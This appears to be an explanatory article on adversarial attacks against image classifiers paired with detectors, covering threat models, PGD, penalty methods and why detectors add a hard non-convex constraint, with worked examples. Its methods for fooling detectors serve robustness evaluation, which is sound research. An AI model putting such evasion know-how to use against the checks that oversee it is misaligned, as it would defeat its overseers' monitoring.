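# Evading adversarial example detectors: two nonlinear constraints and the limits of gradient descent

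## Adversarial examples, detectors and what counts as evading both

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Training classifiers to resist such alterations has proved hard, so many researchers add a detector to recognise and reject altered inputs. Detectors often do very well in their first tests and then fail in later ones. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) tested one published detector, the honeypot defence, against a simple standard attack, and it distinguished attacked images from natural ones almost perfectly. They then built an attack designed to evade the detector. When the detector was set to wrongly reject 5% of natural images, it caught essentially none of the new attacked images,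 even though the permitted change to each image was still too small to notice.

Explaining how both results can be true of the same detector requires some notation and a careful definition of success for an attacker who has to fool two models.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, $x$. In CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (truck, airplane and so on), each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The neural network turns them into one score per class. These raw scores are the logits, $Z(x)$, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

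$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label, $f(x)$, is the class with the largest logit. The letter $f$ also stands for the classifier as a whole.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fits a given label $y$. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to that label, $\mathcal{L}(f,x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$. For example, if the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is then 0.41 if $y$ is the first class, 1.41 if it is the second, and 2.41 if it is the third.

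Training computes how this loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then shifts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and runs the same computation for the pixels. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, a list of 3,072 numbers giving the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, adding a fixed amount to every pixel value whose gradient entry is positive and subtracting the same amount where the entry is negative. This was the "simple standard attack" in the honeypot test above. Stronger attacks, usually projected gradient descent, take many smaller steps.

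*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) reviews competing explanations for why an invisible change can fool a classifier, though the attacks work whichever explanation is correct. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the cause is the way a neuron adds up its many inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Thousands of tiny changes that all push the sum in the same direction can together change it a lot. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected that the neuron's ordinary activation also grows with the number of inputs. They suggested instead that the boundary between two classes runs close to the natural images at a slight tilt.

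### How small is small

An input is natural if nobody made it with an attack in mind. Let $x$ be a natural image with true label $y$, which the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and let $x'$ be an altered copy. An untargeted adversarial example is an $x'$ close to $x$ with $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted one is an $x'$ close to $x$ with $f(x') = t$, where $t$ is a wrong label the attacker picked in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues estimate that targeted attacks are about an order of magnitude harder. They report targeted attacks because they are harder, and a method that can force a wrong label chosen at random can also force some wrong label.

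"Close" needs a number. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the attacker may put between $x$ and $x'$, and the distance depends on the norm. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the change. The two common choices are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$.

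The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (sometimes printed as 0.031) under $\ell_\infty$. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may shift each one by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 of them by the full amount gives a change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an $\ell_2$ length of only 1, but its $\ell_\infty$ size is also 1, about thirty times the budget. A budget therefore needs to specify its norm. *GraphRectify* (2026), on moving detectors from one network to another, still uses 8/255 both to train detectors and to attack them.

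All of this assumes that a change that is small under the chosen norm does not alter what the picture shows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker may be free to rotate an image or paste something into it. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails under these tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

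### What a detector does

Detection appealed to researchers partly because it looked easier than working out what an altered image originally showed. A detector only has to flag the image as altered, and the system can then fall back on a safe action. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give the example of a drone that returns to base, and Metzen and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that calls for a human.

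Most detectors belong to one of a few families:

- A second network, trained on natural and attacked images, outputs the probability that an input is adversarial. The one Metzen and colleagues built branches off from a middle layer of the classifier and reads its internal features.
- A statistical test looks for unusual patterns in the classifier's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for instance, scores inconsistency between layers.
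- A consistency check blurs the input, adds noise to it or coarsens it, and measures how much the classifier's answer moves.

The honeypot defence is a variant of the activation test that adds a trap. Shawn Shan and colleagues train the classifier to reliably mislabel images that contain a chosen pattern. Ordinary attacks tend to find this weakness because it is the easiest to find, and the images they produce then cause activations that resemble the trap's known "signature". The detector flags any input whose activations are too similar to that signature.

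Detectors of every family output a score, higher for more suspicious inputs, and the system rejects inputs that score above a threshold chosen by the defender. Let $g(x)$ be the score minus the threshold, so that $g(x) \le 0$ means "not flagged". For example, feature squeezing, the consistency check of Xu and colleagues, coarsens an image's colours or smooths its pixels, runs the classifier on the original and the altered copy, and sums the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. The sum is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain both times but of different classes. If the detector uses several such alterations, the score is the largest sum. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 1.1402 for CIFAR-10, so $g(x)$ is the score minus 1.1402.

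### Thresholds and scorecards

Xu and colleagues chose that threshold using only natural images, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it. The share of natural images that a detector wrongly flags is its false positive rate. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more natural images, which can make a system unusable because nearly all its inputs are natural. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a 5% false positive rate means about fifty false alarms for every attack.

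A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of adversarial examples caught against the share of natural images wrongly flagged, for each possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen natural image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Bryniarski and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.994 for the honeypot detector against the fast gradient sign method. An earlier attack by Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the AUC of that defence's baseline version to 0.02 within the 8/255 budget. At that level, the detector rates the adversarial image as less suspicious than the natural one in 98 pairs out of 100. A defender could instead flag inputs with unusually low scores, but an attacker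 who knew this would stop lowering the score sooner. Shan and colleagues then added randomness and further layers to the defence, and Bryniarski and colleagues returned to this line of work in 2021.

AUC is a flawed measure of security because it averages over every threshold, including ones no defender would use. In one of the honeypot experiments, the detector beat guessing only at thresholds that rejected more than 70% of natural images. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore report SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the threshold gives an N% false positive rate. An attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target label and the detector does not flag the image, so SR@N does not show how many attacks failed because of the classifier and how many because of the detector. For example, an SR@5 of 94% over 100 attacks could mean that 94 images reached the target label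 and the detector flagged none of them, that all 100 reached it and the detector flagged 6, or that 97 reached it and the detector flagged 3.

They use N = 5 because many detector papers do, and N = 50 as an extreme case in which the defender rejects half of all legitimate inputs. For the same set of altered images, SR@50 can never exceed SR@5, because the stricter threshold flags every image that the looser one flags.

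### What the attacker knows

These numbers mean little unless we know what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and distinguished three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained but does not have the trained copy, so they train a substitute and attack that, hoping the attack also works on the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker has both models, including their parameters, and can compute gradients through each.

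Metzen and colleagues found a large gap between the first two cases on CIFAR-10. When the attacker had only the classifier, their detector was right more than 90% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%. When the attacker could also use the detector's gradient, at some settings the detector was barely better than chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed under 30%. They then retrained the detector against this second kind of attack and got its accuracy back above 70%. This is some evidence of real improvement, but it is weaker than it looks because they tested with the same kind of attack they had trained on. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn against this because a defence can overfit to one attack.

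Xu and colleagues reported that feature squeezing detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They acknowledged that the eleven attacks they tested took no account of the detector. A year later, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

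Evaluations now normally assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Another reason is that a claim of robustness is a claim that *no* permitted attack succeeds, so only the strongest available attack tests it seriously, and full access allows the strongest attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives this as the reason full access became the most common setting in the field. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues see no justification for studying the zero-knowledge attacker, because passing such a test is a bare minimum. Recent detector papers mostly follow this practice. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a statistical detector, gives its attacker access to both models, and *Learning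 to Verify* (2026) calls for every evaluation to attack the detector directly.

Metzen and colleagues reasonably object that access to the detector is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier, because a deployed classifier has to show its answers to users, whereas a detector's score can stay inside the system. But keeping the detector private may add little security. The honeypot designers also claimed security against an attacker who had the classifier but not the trap's signature. Carlini got around this by generating ordinary adversarial examples and averaging their activations to estimate the signature, which works because the defence depends on ordinary attacks resembling it. Some secrets are legitimate even under Kerckhoffs' principle, such as random numbers newly drawn for each input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace and impossible to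 extract by querying the system.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Given both the classifier and the detector, the adaptive attacker's task can be stated exactly.

### Three conditions on one image

Given a natural image $x$, a budget $\varepsilon$ under a named norm and a target label $t$, the attacker needs a single image $x'$ that satisfies

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') = t, \qquad g(x') \le 0.$$

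For an untargeted attack the middle condition becomes $f(x') \neq y$. The pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so that $x'$ is still an image. An $x'$ that meets all three conditions is a joint solution.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives the same definition from the defender's side. It treats the classifier and detector as one system that outputs either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting the natural image $x$ counts as an error, so a detector that rejects every input is not robust. If the system labels $x$ correctly, it is not robust on $x$ exactly when an untargeted joint solution exists.

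Meeting two of the conditions is easy. An unchanged natural image is at distance zero from itself and usually passes the detector, but it does not get the label the attacker wants. Metzen and colleagues counted only images that the classifier got wrong, because an attacker who cares only about the detector could otherwise succeed by changing nothing. A standard attack on the classifier stays within the budget and produces a wrong label, but a good detector flags the result.

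## How attacks on a classifier alone avoid a nonlinear constraint

Without a detector, the attacker only has to keep the altered image close to the original and make the classifier give it the wrong label. Researchers first wrote this as a search for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. Most later attacks instead fix the largest permitted change in advance and look for the most damaging change within that limit, which is much easier to do with gradient descent.

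### The smallest change that works

The first version comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ and a target label $t$, they wanted to solve

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The quantity to minimise is the objective, the conditions after "subject to" are the constraints, and the images that satisfy the constraints make up the allowed set. The pixel constraint is harmless. If a step pushes a value to 1.03, the attacker sets it back to 1.

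The label constraint is much harder to handle. The label either equals $t$ or does not, and a tiny change to the pixels usually leaves it unchanged, so it has no useful gradient. It is also hard to return to the allowed set after a step leaves it. For most constraints, the natural method is projection, which replaces a point with the nearest one in the allowed set. But the nearest image to $x$ with label $t$ is exactly what the attacker is looking for, so projecting onto this set is at least as hard as the original problem.

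The shape of the set adds to the difficulty. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, for example, but a crescent is not. The images that a neural network labels "truck" need not form a convex set, because they may curve around the images of another class or fall into separate pieces. Carlini and Wagner (2016) described the label constraint as "highly non-linear" in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In this literature, a "nonlinear constraint" usually means one that a neural network defines, where the allowed inputs generally do not form a convex set and nobody has an efficient way to project onto it.

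### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues got around the label constraint by moving it into the objective. They added a loss that is low when the classifier favours the target label, and minimised distance and loss together. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, with squared $\ell_2$ distance, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

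Only the harmless constraint remains. The constant $c$ sets how much extra distance the attacker will accept for a given reduction in loss. Szegedy and colleagues attached $c$ to the distance instead, so raising their constant has the opposite effect. They noted that this relaxation would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but gives only an approximation for neural networks. For every network they studied and every image they tried, it still found an adversarial example with barely visible changes.

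Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and settled on a margin loss, which measures how far the target's logit trails the largest of the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW}}(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, the loss is 2. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss falls to zero when the target's logit equals the largest other logit, and it stays at zero if the target's logit rises above that. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that this floor helps because the search only reduces the distance once the image has the target label. A positive $\kappa$ lowers the floor to $-\kappa$, so the search keeps reducing the loss until the target's logit exceeds the largest other logit by $\kappa$.

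The choice of loss affected both how often attacks succeeded and how much they changed the image. On MNIST with randomly chosen targets, the margin loss, which is a difference between logits, found an adversarial example every time. When the same difference was computed from probabilities, only 44% of attempts succeeded in one version of the test. Cross-entropy always succeeded in that version, but its changes were about a quarter larger on average than those made with the margin loss.

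Carlini and Wagner attributed the problem to softmax flattening out. Near a natural image, the classifier is almost certain of its answer, so the target's probability is close to zero and barely changes. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ there and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly 500,000. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, when the classification term outweighs the distance term.

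Even with a good loss, the attacker has to choose $c$. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test, values below 0.1 rarely produced the target label, while values above 1 always did but at a greater distance from the original image. They therefore used binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, lowering $c$ when the attack succeeded and raising it when the attack failed. When comparing losses, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per image and target.

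An attacker cannot find a good $c$ once and reuse it. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best $c$ for the attack on MNIST ranged from $2^{-11}$ for some digits to $2^5$ for others, a factor of more than 65,000.

### Swapping the objective and the constraint

The alternative is to fix the budget $\varepsilon$ and let the loss be the whole objective:

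$$\min_{x' \in S_\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f, x', t), \qquad S_\varepsilon = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

This constraint swap makes distance a constraint instead of the objective, and replaces the label constraint with a loss to optimise. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases its account of attacks and defences on the untargeted form, in which the attacker maximises the loss on the true label.

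The network is as complicated as before, but it is now part of the objective, where gradient descent can handle it. Training a network also means running gradient descent on a non-convex objective, and that works well in practice. A non-convex constraint is harder to handle because the search needs a way to satisfy it again whenever a step violates it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the swapped problem by alternating two operations. It takes a step that lowers the loss, then projects the result back into the allowed set:

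$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{S_\varepsilon}\big(x_k - \alpha \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f, x_k, t)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{S_\varepsilon}$ is the projection. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, attackers usually replace the gradient with its sign, as in the fast gradient sign method. An untargeted attack adds the gradient of the loss on the true label instead of subtracting the gradient of the loss on a target label.

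For the two common norms, the projection of a point $z$ onto the ball around $x$ takes one line. Under $\ell_\infty$ it clips each value separately:

$$\Pi_\infty(z)_i = \min\big(\max(z_i,\, x_i - \varepsilon),\, x_i + \varepsilon\big).$$

Under $\ell_2$ it leaves $z$ alone if it is already inside the ball, and otherwise shrinks the whole change to length $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pi_2(z) = x + \varepsilon\, \frac{z - x}{\|z - x\|_2} \quad \text{if } \|z - x\|_2 > \varepsilon.$$

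Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which complicates the projection slightly. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows that under $\ell_\infty$, clipping to the budget and to the pixel range, in either order, gives the exact projection. Under $\ell_2$, rescaling and clipping in turn always gives an allowed image, but not always the nearest one.

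### Convexity and cheap projection, not linearity

Bryniarski and colleagues explain the advantage of the swap by noting that the remaining constraint is convex. This is more precise than saying the swap removes a nonlinear constraint, because an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits a sum of squares, is also nonlinear. PGD handles it easily because the $\ell_2$ ball is convex and projecting onto it takes very little computation.

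PGD projects after every step, so the projection needs to be quick to compute. If the allowed set is convex, the nearest allowed point is unique, and projection never moves the search further from any point in the set. So if a gradient step followed by projection ends up further from a good adversarial example in the set, the gradient step caused the increase in distance.

A set can be convex without being easy to project onto, and the reverse is also possible. The $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_8$ balls are convex, but Liang and colleagues point out that for such norms there is mostly no formula for the projection, so existing PGD attacks do not cover them. The $\ell_0$ budget, which limits how many values the attacker may change, is easy to project onto but not convex. If the limit is one, the attacker may change only the first value or only the second, but the point halfway between those two images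 changes both and so falls outside the set. Projection only requires keeping the largest changes and undoing the rest. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) uses essentially this procedure. PGD can run on such a set, but without the guarantees that convexity brings.

### Both methods on an image with two pixels

A very small case shows how the two methods behave. Suppose an image has just two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the classifier computes the margin

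$$m = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2.$$

The classifier is correct when $m$ is positive. The natural image is $(1, 1)$, where $m = 1$. The attacker wants to lower $m$ to zero or less, since a tie ($m = 0$) counts as a success.

The first example uses the swap, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2. Both entries of the gradient of $m$, $(2, 1)$, are positive, so each signed step lowers both values by 0.2. The first step reaches $(0.8, 0.8)$, where $m = 0.4$. The second reaches $(0.6, 0.6)$, where $m = -0.2$ and the attack has succeeded. If the attack continues, the third step lands on $(0.4, 0.4)$, outside the budget, and clipping returns it to $(0.5, 0.5)$. There $m = -0.5$, the lowest margin in the allowed square, and further steps change nothing.

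The relaxation minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max(m, 0)$. While $m$ is positive, setting the gradient to zero gives $\delta = (-c, -c/2)$, so the margin at the minimum is $1 - 2.5c$, which reaches zero at $c = 0.4$.

| $c$ | Best point | $\ell_2$ distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.224 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.85) | 0.335 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.447 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.447 | 0 |

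When $c$ is below 0.4, the solution to the relaxed problem is a point that the classifier still labels correctly. When $c$ is 0.4 or higher, the solution is on the decision boundary, at the smallest possible $\ell_2$ distance. Without the floor in $\max(m, 0)$, a larger $c$ would move the solution past the boundary and make the perturbation larger than necessary.

At the boundary, the squared distance rises at a rate of $2 \times 0.447$ per unit moved, and the margin falls at a rate of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$. The penalty holds the point at the boundary only if $c$ is at least the first rate divided by the second, which is 0.4. The right constant depends on how far away the boundary is and how steeply the loss falls on the way to it. Both vary from image to image, which helps explain the enormous range that Rony and colleagues found.

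This classifier is unusually easy to attack because it is linear. Its misclassified points fill a half-plane, which is convex, and projecting $(1, 1)$ onto it gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ in one step, so the original problem needs neither a penalty nor a swap. The DeepFool attack applies this idea to real networks. It treats the network as linear near the current image, steps towards the solution of that simpler problem, and repeats until the label changes.

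### What the swap does not give

The swapped attack ended at $(0.5, 0.5)$, an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.707 from the start, although a misclassified point lay only 0.447 away, because its objective doesn't include distance. An attacker who wants the smallest change can find it by varying the budget $\varepsilon$. Rony and colleagues shrink $\varepsilon$ slightly whenever the current image is adversarial and enlarge it whenever it is not, projecting onto a sphere of the new radius each time. Their untargeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures took less than 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's, and found smaller changes. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) also adapts $\varepsilon$ inside PGD.

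A harder problem is that the objective is still non-convex, so PGD can stop at a local optimum. Mądry and colleagues studied how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that no gradient-based method would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

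Later work gives reasons to be less confident. Liang and colleagues found that the default iteration limits in AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, mostly stopped the search before it reached its best value. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, combines four attacks partly because attacks with similar overall success rates can succeed on different images.

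A failed attack therefore does not prove that no adversarial example exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts a failed attack with a certificate, a proof that no point in the allowed set changes the prediction. However, a loose certificate can fail to prove robustness that exists.

Cross-entropy can also be the wrong loss to optimise, even if the search is perfect. Suppose there are three classes, class 1 is correct, and the attacker can reach only two outputs. One gives the classes probabilities of $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ and the other gives $(0.45, 0.55, 0)$, with a tiny last probability rounded to zero. The cross-entropy for class 1 is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ in the first case and $-\ln 0.45 \approx 0.80$ in the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first output, which is still classified correctly, even though the second is misclassified. Targeted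 attacks have a similar problem. If class 1 is the target, an attacker who minimises cross-entropy picks the second output, where class 2 is the most likely, even though class 1 is the most likely in the first.

This example is a small version of one in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), which also proves that the margin does not have this flaw. If the largest value of $\max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x') - Z_y(x')$ over the allowed set is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, there is none. The swap is therefore exact for a margin loss, provided the attacker finds the true maximum. Cross-entropy gives a guarantee in only one direction. With $K$ classes, a loss above $\ln K$ means that the correct class has a probability below $1/K$, so some other class must have a higher probability, but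 many misclassified images have a loss below $\ln K$.

But an exact objective is not always easier to optimise. Liang and colleagues ran the same improved version of PGD with each loss under $\ell_\infty$ budgets. On CIFAR-10 the margin loss was stronger, leaving the classifier correct on 67.7% of images against 69.4% for cross-entropy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, cross-entropy was stronger, leaving 46.8% correct against 47.5% for the margin loss. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded lowered the ImageNet figure to 45.2%, so each loss found adversarial examples that the other missed.

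Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, identified one problem with the margin loss in targeted attacks. It lowers only the highest-scoring class other than the target, and another class may then take its place. On one defended network, 226 of 512 CIFAR-10 images had some budget at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times. Their replacement loss adds up the amounts by which other classes' scores exceed the target's, so the search reduces them all together.

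They also criticised projection because the gradient is computed without the clipping that follows, so it can keep pushing towards images outside the budget when a successful image inside it lies in another direction. Their attack lets the image exceed the budget during the search but adds a penalty for the excess, and increases the penalty's relative weight when the image strays too far. On average, it found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples than projection did with their new loss. The penalty's weight again had to be tuned, and they used a grid search on each defence to choose the starting weight and the schedule for tightening the limit.

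## Why a detector brings a nonlinear constraint back

The constraint swap works because an attack on a classifier alone has only one requirement defined by a neural network, and the attacker can make it the objective. A detector adds a second such requirement, but the attacker still has only one objective, so one of the two requirements remains a constraint. Bryniarski and colleagues use this to explain why detectors are harder to evaluate than ordinary classifiers.

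### Counting the constraints

A joint solution has to be close to the natural image, get the target label from the classifier and pass the detector. The attacker can make any one of these the objective and keep the other two as constraints.

| Minimise | Subject to | Nonlinear constraints left |
|---|---|---|
| distance, $\lVert x'-x\rVert$ | $f(x')=t$ and $g(x')\le 0$ | two |
| classifier loss, $\mathcal{L}(f,x',t)$ | $\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$ and $g(x')\le 0$ | one, from the detector |
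| detector score, $g(x')$ | $\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$ and $f(x')=t$ | one, from the classifier |

Every row has at least one nonlinear constraint when the detector is present. Removing the detector would leave the middle row with none, which is the ordinary PGD attack.

In general, if an attack must meet $k$ nonlinear requirements, one can become the objective and the other $k-1$ remain as constraints. Fooling a classifier alone is the case $k=1$, which leaves no nonlinear constraint. Adding a detector makes $k=2$ and leaves one. *KoALA* (2025) combines two detection tests, one based on the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) and one on the $\ell_0$ norm. An attacker who treats the two tests separately has $k=3$, which leaves two nonlinear constraints.

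The argument depends on each requirement staying a separate function, so it does not rule out encoding several of them in a single function, as some attacks do.

### Every projection becomes an attack on the detector

The middle row is the closest to standard PGD, so it is the natural one to try. The attacker takes a step that lowers the classifier loss and may land on an image that the detector flags. PGD then calls for the nearest allowed image. Leaving the budget aside for a moment, the projection of a point $z$ onto the unflagged set $U$ is

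$$\Pi_U(z) = \arg\min_{x'} \|x'-z\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') \le 0.$$

This is the smallest-change problem that Szegedy and colleagues began with, but with the detector in place of the classifier and "not flagged" in place of the target label. The earlier swap saved the attacker from running one minimum-distortion attack on the classifier. Now the attacker must run one on the detector after every step that ends on a flagged image, and the result must also stay within the distortion budget.

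One of the detector evasion attacks in *GraphRectify* takes 40 projected steps. If each projection took as many gradient steps as Carlini and Wagner's 200,000-step search, a single image would need about 8 million gradient steps. At the speed of Rony and colleagues' later attack, though, 40 projections would take less than half a minute.

So the computation required would not alone stop a patient attacker. The more serious problem is that these fast methods find a nearby unflagged image but don't guarantee that it is the nearest one.

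Projecting onto a convex set never moves the search farther from any allowed point. The textbook *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) uses this guarantee to prove that PGD approaches the best allowed point when the objective is also convex. On a non-convex set, even a perfect projection can move the search closer to some allowed points but farther from others, possibly including the one the attacker needs.

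### The two-pixel image with a detector

The two-pixel example shows all of this on a small scale. The natural image is $(1,1)$, the classifier is wrong when $m = 2x_1+x_2-2$ is zero or less, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.5. The standard attack ends at $(0.5,0.5)$. Suppose a defender has seen this and builds a detector that flags everything less than 0.3 from that point:

$$g(x) = 0.3 - \|x-(0.5,\,0.5)\|_2.$$

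The natural image is 0.707 from the centre of the disc, so it passes. The unflagged set is everything outside the disc, and it is not convex. For example, the detector passes both $(0.5,0.8)$ and $(0.8,0.5)$ but flags the point halfway between them.

| Point | Margin $m$ | Distance from disc centre | Classifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | wrong | flags |
| (0.5, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.3 | wrong | passes |
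| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.3 | correct | passes |
| (0.5, 0.9) | −0.1 | 0.4 | wrong | passes |

Both $(0.5,0.8)$ and $(0.5,0.9)$ are joint solutions. Suppose the attacker has reached $(0.5,0.5)$ and wants to project it onto the unflagged set. Every point on the circle is 0.3 away, so the points within the budget, which form a quarter-circle from $(0.5,0.8)$ to $(0.8,0.5)$, are all equally good projections. Only about a quarter of this arc, the end near $(0.5,0.8)$, is misclassified. If the attacker happens to pick $(0.8,0.5)$, the classifier labels the input correctly again, and the distance to the joint solution at $(0.5,0.9)$ grows from 0.4 to 0.5. Projection onto a convex set can never increase the distance to a point in that set.

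Starting outside the disc avoids the tie, but the attack can still fail. Suppose the attacker starts at $(1,1)$, takes signed steps of 0.2 as before, and projects exactly. The first step reaches $(0.8,0.8)$, which the detector passes. The second reaches $(0.6,0.6)$, which is misclassified but inside the disc, so the projection moves it to the nearest unflagged point, about $(0.712,0.712)$. There $m$ is 0.136, so the classifier is correct. The next step goes to $(0.512,0.512)$, and the projection returns it to $(0.712,0.712)$. The attack repeats this forever without finding a joint solution.

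The outcome depends on details that have little to do with the detector's quality. If the attacker uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, small steps from $(1,1)$ lead directly to $(0.6,0.8)$. This is the nearest misclassified point, and it happens to lie just outside the disc, so the attack succeeds. But if the same attack starts from $(0.95,0.55)$, as it might after a random restart, it gets stuck at $(0.8,0.5)$.

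Barber and Ha (2017), in *Gradient descent with nonconvex constraints*, prove that PGD converges quickly on a non-convex set if the set's boundary is well behaved, the search starts close enough to the solution, and the objective curves upwards like a bowl in the directions that matter. One quantity they use to describe the boundary is the set's reach, the largest distance from the set within which every point has a single nearest point in the set. The unflagged set here has a reach of 0.3, the radius of the disc, and the tie occurs exactly at that distance.

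None of these conditions is guaranteed in an attack on a real detector. A classifier's loss is not bowl-shaped, and the attacker does not know in advance where a solution is. The boundary may also have corners. In one of Barber and Ha's examples, the allowed set is the whole plane except one quadrant. Points on the diagonal of the missing quadrant have two nearest allowed points, one on each edge, however close they are to the corner, so the reach is zero. Many detectors use ReLU units, neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a detector can have a boundary made of flat pieces, and corners like this one can occur where the pieces meet.

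A detector adds to the count only if its unflagged set is hard to project onto. If the detector in the example instead flagged every image with $x_1$ below 0.55, the unflagged set would be a half-plane. Clipping would enforce the constraint, and PGD would end at the joint solution $(0.55,0.5)$.

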